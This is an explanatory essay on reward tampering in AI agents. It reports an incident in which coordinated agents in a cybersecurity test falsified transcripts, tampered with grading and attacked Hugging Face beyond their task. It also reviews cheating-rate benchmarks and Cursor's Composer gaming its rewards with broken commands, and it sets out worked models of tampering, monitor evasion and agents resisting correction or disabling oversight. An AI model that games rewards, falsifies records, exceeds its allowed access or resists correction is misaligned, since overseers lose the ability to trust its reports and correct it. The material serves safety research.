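The incident took place during an OpenAI cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

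Many agents had tasks that were impossible because no one could exploit the flaw they were meant to use. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

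Instead, they spent days looking for a way around the check. They tried to swap the target program for an easier one, alter their transcripts and tamper with the grading process. METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period METR studied ended.

The actual scoring rule thus had little to do with what the agents did. If OpenAI had used the check, the agents would have had the same reasons to behave the same way, at least until one of their experiments revealed that the check was real. They passed up a reward within their reach because they predicted that they wouldn't get it.

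Some of those experiments resemble the one with the sheet of paper in Cohen's argument. Agents set up automatic triggers that would send information about the scorer back to the board after they had submitted their answers. A few risked failing their own tasks to benefit the group, which is odd for an agent that wants only its own reward, but many of these agents thought they had already lost. Their recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told one that it had nothing to lose.

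METR and OpenAI differ on how much the agents managed to alter their records. METR found 96 transcripts, about 7% of its sample, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of an action, all of them in small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's account, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts containing the false results, and METR thinks a scorer checking for the intended flaw would probably have read transcripts like these.

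Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how the agents were scored, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. An agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing score whether it admitted this or OpenAI caught it cheating. An agent that believed this would expect to gain from cheating even with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Knox thinks this was probably one reason the agents cheated.

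The incident partly supports Ngo. The most elaborate attempt at tampering so far came from models that had already received rewards for cheating in simpler ways. OpenAI also saw little evidence that the models tried to fool human reviewers, the case for which Ngo made an exception. Financiarul also describes an Anthropic experiment that offers similar support. After Anthropic had repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in training, the model was more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers.

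If simple gaming in training usually leads to complex tampering later, designers who watch only for edits to the reward function would notice the problem late. However, the link to the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI's own account, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Capable models that seldom cheat

Later tests suggest that skill and the rate of cheating don't always rise together. In July 2026, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs for each of five models. The cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counts any out-of-scope action as cheating, which covers much more than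 tampering with a scorer.

The security company Gray Swan has since compared newer models on 25 scenarios in which they could get a high score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself. With only 25 scenarios, the percentages may depend heavily on which ones the company chose, but that choice probably doesn't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

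Lack of skill is unlikely to explain why GPT-6.2 Astra cheats so rarely. It probably has a high chance of completing the six steps once it begins, but it seldom begins. OpenAI found a similar difference within a single model. After the Hugging Face incident, it measured how often the model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's public products, even though its skills were the same. METR's added instructions had almost no effect on o3 in 2025, so either newer models follow such instructions better or the supporting software accounts for much of the drop.

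A low rate can also mean the test misses some cheating. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggested using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring function and closing them instead of penalising the model.

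## How learning during deployment changes the answer

Suppose the parcel robot finishes training without editing the scoring program, then edits it on its first day at work. The reward it now receives can't have influenced its training. Whether that reward influences what it does next depends mainly on whether its weights are still changing.

### The same first day with frozen and changing weights

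By the same-seed argument, the robots in the two warehouses where overwriting the score gives 100 and −100 start the day with the same weights and press the same keys at the same moment. If engineers have frozen the weights, the two networks are still identical on the second day. If a learning algorithm is still updating them, the networks diverge when the robots overwrite their scores, because the algorithm then receives the reward for tampering for the first time. The robot that gets 100 becomes more likely to overwrite its score again, and the one that gets −100 becomes less likely.

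But freezing the weights doesn't undo the edit, so the altered program keeps recording high scores after the robot has left the console. If engineers train the next version of the robot on those records months later without correcting them, the reward for tampering still affects the new weights.

Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns while in use, because tampering can occur when an agent takes its reward-optimizing actions in the same environment that computes the reward. This is clearest when the agent also learns about its environment and rewards there. They acknowledge that developers often collect data and train in separate phases. They expect many of their results to carry over to that setting in some form, but leave the details for further work.

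### The first visit in numbers

Suppose the robot chooses at the start of each episode between sorting, for a reward of 1, and tampering, for a reward of 100. A softmax policy has a score for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to that score. If the robot tampers with probability 0.001, the score for tampering is 6.91 lower than the score for sorting, since ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91.

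The robot learns by plain REINFORCE, with a step size of 0.1 and no baseline. After one tampering episode, the score for tampering rises by 0.1 × 100 × (1 − 0.001) = 9.99, and the score for sorting falls by the same amount. The difference between the scores goes from −6.91 to 13.07. This raises the probability of tampering from 0.001 to 0.999998, so the robot now sorts only about once in 476,000 episodes.

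With this update rule, the size of the reward strongly affects how much the probability of tampering rises. If tampering gave a reward of 2, the same update would raise that probability only from 0.001 to about 0.0015.

Many practical algorithms first normalize the rewards in a batch of episodes by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The result for each episode is its advantage. Suppose that in a batch of 64, one tampering episode gets a reward of 100 and the others get 1 each. The average reward is (63 + 100)/64 = 2.55 and the standard deviation is 12.28, so tampering has an advantage of (100 − 2.55)/12.28, or about 7.9. If tampering gave a reward of c, the standard deviation and tampering's distance from the average would both be proportional to c − 1. The advantage is therefore √63, or about 7.9, for any c above 1. One update averaged over the batch raises the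 probability of tampering from 0.001 to only about 0.001025.

For this robot, a tampering reward of 2 has the same effect as a reward of a million. But if tampering gives less than sorting, meaning any c below 1, the advantage is −7.9 and the probability falls.

The small effects of repeated tampering episodes can still add up to a habit. A batch that contains only sorting has 64 equal rewards, so every advantage is 0 and the update doesn't lower the probability of tampering. At first, about one batch in 16 contains a tampering episode. Each such batch raises the odds of tampering by about 2.5%, which makes the next one come sooner. After roughly 700 batches, or 45,000 episodes, the robot tampers half the time. By the time it tampers in 1% of episodes, it has done so more than 90 times, so engineers who read the logs have had many chances to notice, compared with one under the plain update.

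### A frozen model that can see its past rewards

A language model can change its behaviour without changing its weights, because its answers depend on its context, the text it receives as input. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, count this as reinforcement learning, since their definition lets an agent that learns by trial and error adapt "by any means", including through feedback in its context. Suppose a frozen language model controls the parcel robot, and each morning its context includes a log of past episodes and their rewards. If the log includes a reward for tampering, that reward can affect what the robot does that day.

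In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models do use such rewards. They had models with frozen weights attempt a task many times, each time showing them their earlier answers, each with a number labelled "Reward". They told the models either to try something new or to improve on the answers with the highest rewards. The models did better as the context grew on number puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics. They did worse when the researchers left out the rewards. On the puzzles and the creative writing, the models improved even though they graded their own answers.

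Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that the rewards contribute little to the improvement. They kept the earlier answers in the context but reversed the rewards, replaced them with random numbers or removed them. On two sets of programming problems and the same science simulation, performance improved almost as much as with the true rewards. They then gave six models fixed sets of five earlier answers, testing 360 model-task pairs. Performance with true rewards was better than with no context in 147 pairs, but better than with both random and reversed rewards in only 14. This count probably understates the effect of the rewards, because ties are counted as no benefit from the rewards, and a problem that a model solves under every condition can only produce ties.

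Kwon and colleagues also measured how often the model Qwen-3.5-9B repeated one of ten stored answers. It produced one of them 16.3% of the time without having seen them, and 34.3% of the time when it saw them without rewards. The researchers estimate that the reward has about 14% as much influence as the presence of the answer. But that estimate appears to rest on the worst stored answer, whereas a robot that has tampered would see its best one. Showing the best answer raised its repetition rate from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding the true rewards raised it to 3.0%. In this case the reward raised the rate at least as much as seeing the answer did, although all these rates are low.

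If the robot mostly imitates its log, one recorded tampering episode could make it tamper more often in both warehouses, even where the log shows a reward of −100. If it mostly follows rewards, only the robot with the reward of 100 would tamper more often. The recurrent network clearly used its rewards, but training through many button swaps had prepared it to do so. In either case, engineers can reverse what the robot learned from the log by deleting the entry, whereas reversing a change in weights requires a copy of the weights from before the visit.

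### Products that learn from their users

In 2025, most deployed language models kept the same weights between releases. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes an exception, the Tab model in the code editor Cursor, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward function, a suggestion gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 otherwise, while making no suggestion gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should make no suggestion when p is below 25%. Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

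Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so something it does once in a billion requests would happen about every two and a half days. A training run of 100,000 episodes would almost certainly never include it. Since every user gets the same weights, one such event can slightly change the suggestions everyone sees.

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version on a set of tests and can release it as often as every five hours. In a comparison among live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Live use supplies only part of the training, and *Cursor Fits Its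 Model to Its Agent* (2026), an article from deeplearning.ai, describes reinforcement learning in a simulated setup for the later Composer 2.5.

Open-source developers have also tried the approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with a code completion plugin. The plugin reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass, even if the user is only pausing to think.

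Composer found two ways to exploit its rewards. One relied on Cursor discarding any example in which Composer tried to use a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor responded by counting these examples as negative.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain why training strengthened an action whose examples it discarded, but the softmax policy may explain it. Suppose an agent on a hopeless task either makes an honest attempt, for a reward of −1, or sends a broken command, which produces no update. Each honest attempt lowers its own score and raises the score for the broken command. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.001 for the broken command, the agent sends broken commands half the time after about 5,000 episodes, although no reward for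 doing so has ever reached the learning algorithm. An action can therefore become common because the alternatives were penalized. As in the same-seed argument, the reward Cursor would have assigned to a broken command had no influence until Cursor started including it in training.

In the second exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and asking let it avoid a penalty. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking. Through monitoring, Cursor saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward function.

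Composer didn't edit its reward function in either case. The broken commands come closer to tampering than the questions do, because they determined which results the learning algorithm received. Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, since a model can exploit every stage from data collection to the reward calculation. They also think it is harder to get away with, because users trying to get work done will object. This has been true of the exploits they report, but those objections would be a weaker check on an agent that changed how the system records them.

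### Retraining after a tampering episode

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes a setting in which developers can rely on correcting an AI as they go. Stakes are low if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult situation. When a new one arises, the AI may handle it badly for a while, but it trains on the results before it does much harm. One condition for low stakes is that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources.

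In Christiano's formal version, the goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most a constant times ρk√T. Here T is the number of decisions, and the latency k is the delay before data from one decision can influence another. ρ is the most that any one decision can change the total outcome, assuming an aligned system makes all later decisions.

When the parcel robot picks a wrong bin, it loses 2 units of reward, because it gets −1 instead of +1. Suppose that k is 100 parcels and the constant is 1. Over a million parcels, the bound permits a loss of 2 × 100 × 1,000 = 200,000, or 0.2 per parcel. Over 100 million parcels, it permits only 0.02 per parcel. But if the robot can lock its supervisor out for good and stop sorting, one decision can lose the reward from every remaining parcel. With a million parcels left, ρ is then about a million and the bound permits a loss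 of 100 billion. That is 100,000 times the reward available from those parcels, so the bound no longer rules out any failure.

The stakes are high in this setting, even though the robot still only handles parcels. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compares AI systems to employees who do more and more of the world's work. If things go badly, these employees may take over the mechanisms people would have used to give the work to someone else, rather than just embezzle a little money, and eventually nobody can undo the changes.

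Retraining can also fail when stakes are low. Christiano's argument assumes that the AI trains on the actual value of its decisions, because he wants to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. The parcel robot trains on whatever reward the console sends, which is 100 when the robot overwrites the score. Retraining corrects only mistakes that get bad feedback, and tampering gets excellent feedback, so more training makes it more common.

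Suppose engineers discover the edit and decide to give −100 for tampering. If the robot has made the program return 1,000 at every step, their new rule may never run. The constant reward also no longer distinguishes good work from bad. With normalized rewards, every advantage is then 0, so the weights stop changing and the robot keeps whatever habits it had. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own. Its update replaces the reward function with one that always gives the maximum.

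Even if the engineers restore the program and the penalty works, the robot may take a long time to unlearn tampering. After one plain update, the robot in the example tampers with probability 0.999998. REINFORCE changes the scores in proportion to the probability of the action not taken, which is now about two in a million, so a penalty of −100 at first lowers the difference between the scores by only about 0.00004. It takes roughly 24,000 penalized episodes to bring the probability of tampering down to one half. The engineers would do better to reload the weights they saved before the visit, provided they know when it happened and the robot hasn't reached the saved copies.

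Christiano concedes that his bound is proven only for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but he expects something similar to hold for networks and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with that. The parcel robot's slow recovery shows why the learning algorithm matters. Christiano also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety, since a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

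### How firmly goals resist new feedback

The policy with two scores has no goals, so its slow recovery is purely mechanical. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo asks what happens when a policy does have goals and its developers keep training it. He expects this to be normal for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can), because such systems will probably keep receiving updates while in use.

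Ngo finds it plausible that a policy's goals would change easily, because a very capable system would learn a lot from a few examples. Developers who notice misbehaviour could then quickly train it away. He also finds it plausible that the goals would hardly change, even after many penalties, because it may be much easier to change what a system believes than what it wants. A penalised system might just learn that people catch this kind of misbehaviour. Ngo adds that people also learn quickly, yet often keep their drive to survive, or desires they acquired in childhood, despite a lot of negative experience.

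Suppose a camera watches the warehouse console 20% of the time. If the robot tampers while the camera is on, the supervisor sees it and gives the robot −100. If the camera is off, the robot keeps the 100 it gets from tampering. If the robot can see whether the camera is on, these rewards train it to tamper only when the camera is off. If it can't, the average reward for tampering is still 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 100 = 60, compared with 1 for sorting. The supervisor would have to catch tampering more than 49.5% of the time to make sorting the better choice.

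Ngo calls a disaster an online outer alignment failure if better rewards during deployment would easily have prevented it. If the goals were by then too fixed to change easily, he looks for a cause earlier in training. Perhaps better rewards would have worked while the goals were still flexible, or perhaps the policy tended so strongly towards those goals that hardly any rewards could have overcome the tendency. He treats ease as a matter of degree and doesn't say whether changing a goal in 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates should count as easy.

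Ngo suggests that anyone who wants a sharper boundary use Christiano's distinction and ask whether feedback could change a policy's goals before the policy causes a catastrophe. Even very good feedback would probably come too late if the policy could quickly disable human control over its training. Ngo expects that asking how firm the goals are will usually be easier, because Christiano's distinction requires predicting how AI will affect the world.

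A commenter on Ngo's essay goes further, arguing that an AI that no longer wanted updates would probably modify its training process to secretly cancel their effects. The number of updates needed to change its goals would then hardly matter. Another commenter points out that Ngo treats learning as something that happens to the AI, whereas an AI may also respond to knowing that people are updating it. This point seems right for any agent that understands its own training, including the one in Turner's argument from present aims.

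### The debate over the "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn this way throughout their lives. They argue that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that future agents will learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. To let people steer such an agent, they propose using a neural network as the reward function. It would combine the measurements to suit the user's goal. If the goal is better fitness, for example, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would also be trained further on how satisfied the user is.

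Silver and Sutton see this as a safety benefit, because people could often correct a bad reward function gradually, by trial and error. In a well-known thought experiment, an agent maximizes the number of paperclips. Such an agent would get a new reward function when people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, and that agents acting on their own for long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. They also expect the time needed to act in the physical world to slow AI progress somewhat.

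Byrnes (2025) replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the user's feedback is one more thing the agent can manipulate. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If its reward depends on the user's satisfaction, it could force the user to report being satisfied. In his view, letting feedback choose among many reward functions doesn't help if every one of them would lead a capable agent to do something dangerous.

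Byrnes agrees that trial and error works today. Developers train an agent, see what it does, turn it off if they don't like the result, change the reward function or the environment, and try again. He expects this to fail once agents plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. An agent might then hide its intentions until nobody could easily turn it off. Training normally corrects a bad plan after the agent has tried it and received the reward, but if the agent plans to edit the reward function or copy itself to another computer, "an after-the-fact update is already too late".

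Cursor's experience gives Silver and Sutton limited support. Composer exploited its rewards in two ways, and the developers noticed both and trained the next versions on better rewards. But Composer couldn't stop them from changing the reward function, so this is evidence only about Christiano's low-stakes setting. The paperclip example assumes the same setting, because people's concern has to change the reward function before the agent can prevent the change.

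Byrnes's argument also assumes that the agent plans around its reward or some other aim its developers would want to change. A user might object to an agent's first clumsy attempts at pressure, when it can't yet force anyone to do anything, and the resulting negative rewards might teach it to leave users alone. That lesson might not last, because an agent that keeps exploring as it grows more capable may discover that pressure now works.

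In a 2025 comment on his own essay, Byrnes predicted that developers would very soon use their usual methods to fix the kind of dishonesty seen in o3. Since then, Gray Swan's comparison has shown that some developers' newest models seldom cheat, while others' still cheat often.

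## Evaluating future outcomes with the current reward function

Once a robot has edited its scoring program, it may be too late to correct it, so some researchers have looked for a way to make the edit unattractive to the robot beforehand. In their proposal, the agent still predicts what its actions will lead to, but it scores every predicted state with its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function along the way. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. Engineers build the agent to plan this way, whereas Turner expects some agents to learn to judge plans by their present aims.

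### The same plan under two sums

At every time step, the agent reads the settings of its reward function. For each policy it could follow, it predicts the states up to the end of the episode, runs the current reward function on each of them and adds up the results. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest total. The settings may have changed by the next step, when the agent reads them again and makes a new plan.

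Suppose the agent is choosing at time k and the episode ends at time m. A standard agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

and a current-RF agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where both sums run from t = k + 1 to m. The only difference is the index on Θ. If the parcel robot edits the program on the console, it changes Θₜ for later times, which can raise the standard sum without a single parcel moving. It can't change Θₖ, because those are the settings at the moment of choice and no action alters the past. The edit can affect the current-RF sum only by changing which states follow.

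In the earlier example, a standard robot compares 990,000 for editing the program with 1,000 for sorting. A current-RF robot scores both plans with the program running now, which adds 0 whenever no parcel lands in a bin, so it gives a total of 0 to walking ten steps and spending the other 990 at the keyboard. If it planned to return to the conveyor after the edit, it would miss about twenty parcels and score 980, which is still less than 1,000. It calculates the same totals in the other warehouse, where a lock sets every later reward to 0 after an edit. It therefore keeps sorting in both warehouses, although it could run the edited program in its simulator and see what it returns.

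Evaluating future outcomes with the current reward function requires a small change to the usual setup, in which an agent only receives numbers. The agent must also be able to run the reward function on states it has only imagined, which Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call "query access" in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The reward that the current function returns for an unvisited state can therefore still affect what the agent does. If a bug in the function gave a reward of 5 per step for standing beside the console, a robot using this method would go and stand there, gaming the function without tampering with it.

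### From Gödel machines to realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues think the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, the formula that defines what it is trying to achieve. Before it runs a rewrite, it has to prove that

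utility of switching to the new code > utility of continuing with the old code

The machine uses its current utility function to evaluate both rewriting itself and continuing as it is. To replace that function with one that always returns the maximum, the machine would have to prove that the replacement is useful as measured by the old function. Continuing includes searching for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for a later one. The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove to be useful.

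Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of the reward inputs the machine will receive over the rest of its life. With that function, the proof requirement seems to offer little protection against tampering outside the machine, because a future in which the machine could take over whatever sends its reward inputs would score very highly. Scoring the future with the current function helps the parcel robot because its program counts parcels in bins instead of using the numbers that arrive from the console.

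Everitt and colleagues also credit two works from 2011, one by Daniel Dewey and one by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes Dewey's idea as an agent that doesn't know the true utility function, learns about it from observations, and tries to improve the state of the world by that function. The paper contrasts agents that maximize reward with agents that maximize a utility function u over states. The value of an action is Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r for a reward maximizer and Σ B(s | a) u(s), which doesn't include the reward, for a utility maximizer. Here B gives the agent's beliefs about the state s and the reward r. The paper compares this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users pleasant delusions and which a reward maximizer would enter but a utility maximizer would not.

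In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved that a self-modifying agent won't change its utility function if it evaluates each modification with its current one. His agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain, since he sees no reason for it to make the effort otherwise.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops this condition and compares three kinds of agent. Its example is a chess program that gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discovers a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command instead of a move lets the program replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and careless play earns 0.1.

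A "hedonistic" agent judges each future state by the utility function it will have by then. Typing the command gives it 1 per step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, compared with 60 for good play, so it types the command. A "realistic" agent uses its present function and predicts that its later self, satisfied with any move, would play carelessly. It therefore values the command at only 10 and plays chess. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function, but predicts that it will keep playing well whatever it does to itself. It expects 60 either way, so it is indifferent to typing the command.

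The 2016 paper proves that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it switches to will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard's result is weaker because it shows only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification. Ignorant agents also have such a policy, but they can have other optimal policies that wreck their own code. The 2016 theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. It also doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the program that reports who won, which would falsify the input to its utility function.

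Two years later, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) described these agents as differing in how they predict the future. Agents now called TI-considering predict what will happen if they adopt a policy now and something later changes it, while those now called TI-ignoring predict as though the policy will stay in place forever.

### Two rocks and a diamond

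A current-RF agent is time-inconsistent (TI) if its reward function changes and it abandons its old plan for one that suits the new function. A TI-considering agent takes such changes into account when it plans. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions, although it will actually follow whichever function it has at the time.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid containing two rocks and a diamond, which the agent can push into a goal area. The designers want the diamond there and the rocks kept out, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The implemented reward function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1. Each setting has its own tile, and the agent flips the setting by stepping on it. A user stands on another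 tile, and when the agent goes there, both settings are reset to their intended values.

The initial settings wrongly give +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The designers assume the agent will pass the user and stay off the setting tiles, so doing otherwise counts as tampering.

The table gives the reward per step once an agent has arranged the objects as well as possible for each pair of settings. It assumes the goal area has room for all three objects.

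| Rock and diamond settings | Objects in the goal area | Reward from these settings | Score by the initial settings | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1, −1 (initial) | two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| +1, +1 (diamond setting flipped) | two rocks and the diamond | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| −1, +1 (corrected by the user) | the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1, −1 (rock setting flipped) | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

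A standard agent pursues the reward of 3 per step. Suppose it has 100 steps left in which to collect reward, and flipping the diamond setting and fetching the diamond takes ten of them. Tampering then brings 3 × 90 = 270, compared with 200 for the two rocks alone, so the agent avoids the user, steps on the diamond tile and collects everything.

A TI-considering agent predicts the same future but scores it with the initial settings, which give the diamond −1. Tampering is worth 1 × 90 = 90 and the rocks alone are worth 200, so the agent leaves the tiles alone. A visit to the user would lead to a correction, after which the agent would bring in the diamond and keep the rocks out. The initial settings score that outcome at −1 per step, or −100 in total. If walking around the user takes two extra steps, the detour lowers the total by only 4, so the agent takes it and collects the rocks.

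A TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will go on collecting rocks whatever happens to the settings. It calculates that the route past the user is worth 200 and the detour 196, so it walks through the user's tile, which corrects the settings. At the next step, the agent reads that diamonds now count +1 and rocks −1, and makes a new plan to fetch the diamond, as the designers wanted.

The TI-considering agent does worst by the intended reward, at −2 per step. The standard agent gets −1 because the diamond it collects makes up for one of the rocks. This ranking depends on the initial settings being wrong. If they had been right, the TI-considering agent would have collected only the diamond and kept off the tiles, while a standard agent would have flipped the rock setting to get 3 per step.

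The TI-ignoring agent's success also depends on the map. It received the correction only because the user stood on its shortest route. If the diamond tile had been on that route, the agent would have walked over it just as readily and then collected all three objects. Its indifference can also waste effort, because if the correction comes after it has pushed both rocks into the goal area, it has to push them out again.

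### What the causal diagrams rule out

Everitt and colleagues support their general claims with causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it is trying to maximize, and circles represent everything else, such as the state of the grid and the settings of the reward function. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it.

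In the diagrams, an event can be an instrumental goal (a means to more reward) only if a chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

A standard agent's action can affect its reward in two ways. It can change the next state, as when the agent pushes an object into the goal area, which is how designers want the agent to earn its reward. It can also change the next settings of the reward function, which then affect the reward. A standard agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (Claim 1), unless that function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because then the agent has nothing to gain.

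Current-RF optimization removes the arrow from the later settings to the reward. For a TI-considering agent, a longer chain remains, from an action to the next settings, to the next action, to a later state, and then to a reward. The later settings can therefore still change what the agent's later self does, though not how the agent scores the future. Under three assumptions, the only possible instrumental goal this agent has for its reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2).

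"Preserving" the reward function here requires only that every policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the present one. The reward values can change. If someone changed the parcel program to give +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, the best way to sort would stay the same, so a TI-considering robot would have no reason to prevent the change.

The longer chain is also missing for a TI-ignoring agent, because the agent plans as if it would choose every later action using the present reward function, without looking at the later settings. According to Claim 3, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. The claim needs only two of the three assumptions.

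A TI-ignoring robot therefore makes the same plan whatever program an edit would install. A TI-considering robot simulates the edited program to predict what its later self would do, then scores the result with today's program. If the edited program gave 1,000 for every parcel in the right bin, the later robot would keep sorting, and the robot would lose only the time spent walking to make the edit. If it instead gave 1,000 for every parcel stacked by the door, the later robot would stop sorting, and almost all the remaining parcels would go unsorted. Raising the 1,000 to a million would change neither result, because the later robot would behave the same way.

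The TI-considering algorithm requires more computing than the TI-ignoring algorithm because it also predicts the reward function's settings. It starts at the last decision and works backwards, finding the best action for every possible state under every possible setting. In the grid, it has to consider each arrangement of the objects with four pairs of settings.

### Where the three assumptions fail

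Claims 2 and 3 both assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption fails if somebody else reads the function and reacts to it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

For example, a neighbouring warehouse's robot might offer to lend the parcel robot a second conveyor if the parcel robot edits its program to also reward sorting the neighbour's parcels. With the second conveyor, the parcel robot could sort 1,500 of its own parcels instead of 1,000. A TI-ignoring robot expects to keep sorting its own parcels after the edit, so it scores the edit at 1,500 and makes it. A TI-considering robot also predicts how much time its later self would spend on the neighbour's parcels, and makes the edit only if it would still sort more than 1,000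 of its own. Both robots can therefore have a reason to tamper, even though they score the future with their current program.

Claim 2 also assumes that the reward function is uninformative, meaning that the agent learns nothing about how the world will develop by observing the function's later settings. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that modifies the function because the user's reaction might reveal something useful. Suppose the supervisor knows whether fragile parcels will arrive tonight and the robot doesn't. The robot could delete the penalty for dropping parcels and see whether the supervisor hurries to restore it. If so, the robot knows to slow down, which the current reward function will reward. Designers can prevent this in a TI-ignoring agent by having it assume that its later selves won't see the later settings. The agent then expects no benefit from the experiment, so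 Claim 3 doesn't require an uninformative reward function.

The last assumption both claims need is that the reward function is state-based, meaning that its score for a future moment depends on the state of the world at that moment and not on the reward function then in force. Suppose the parcel program adds a bonus whenever the console records a reward above 100. Making the edit would then score higher even under today's program. The same problem arises for a robot whose current standard is to receive high numbers from the console, and for Schmidhuber's machine if it can reach the source of its reward inputs.

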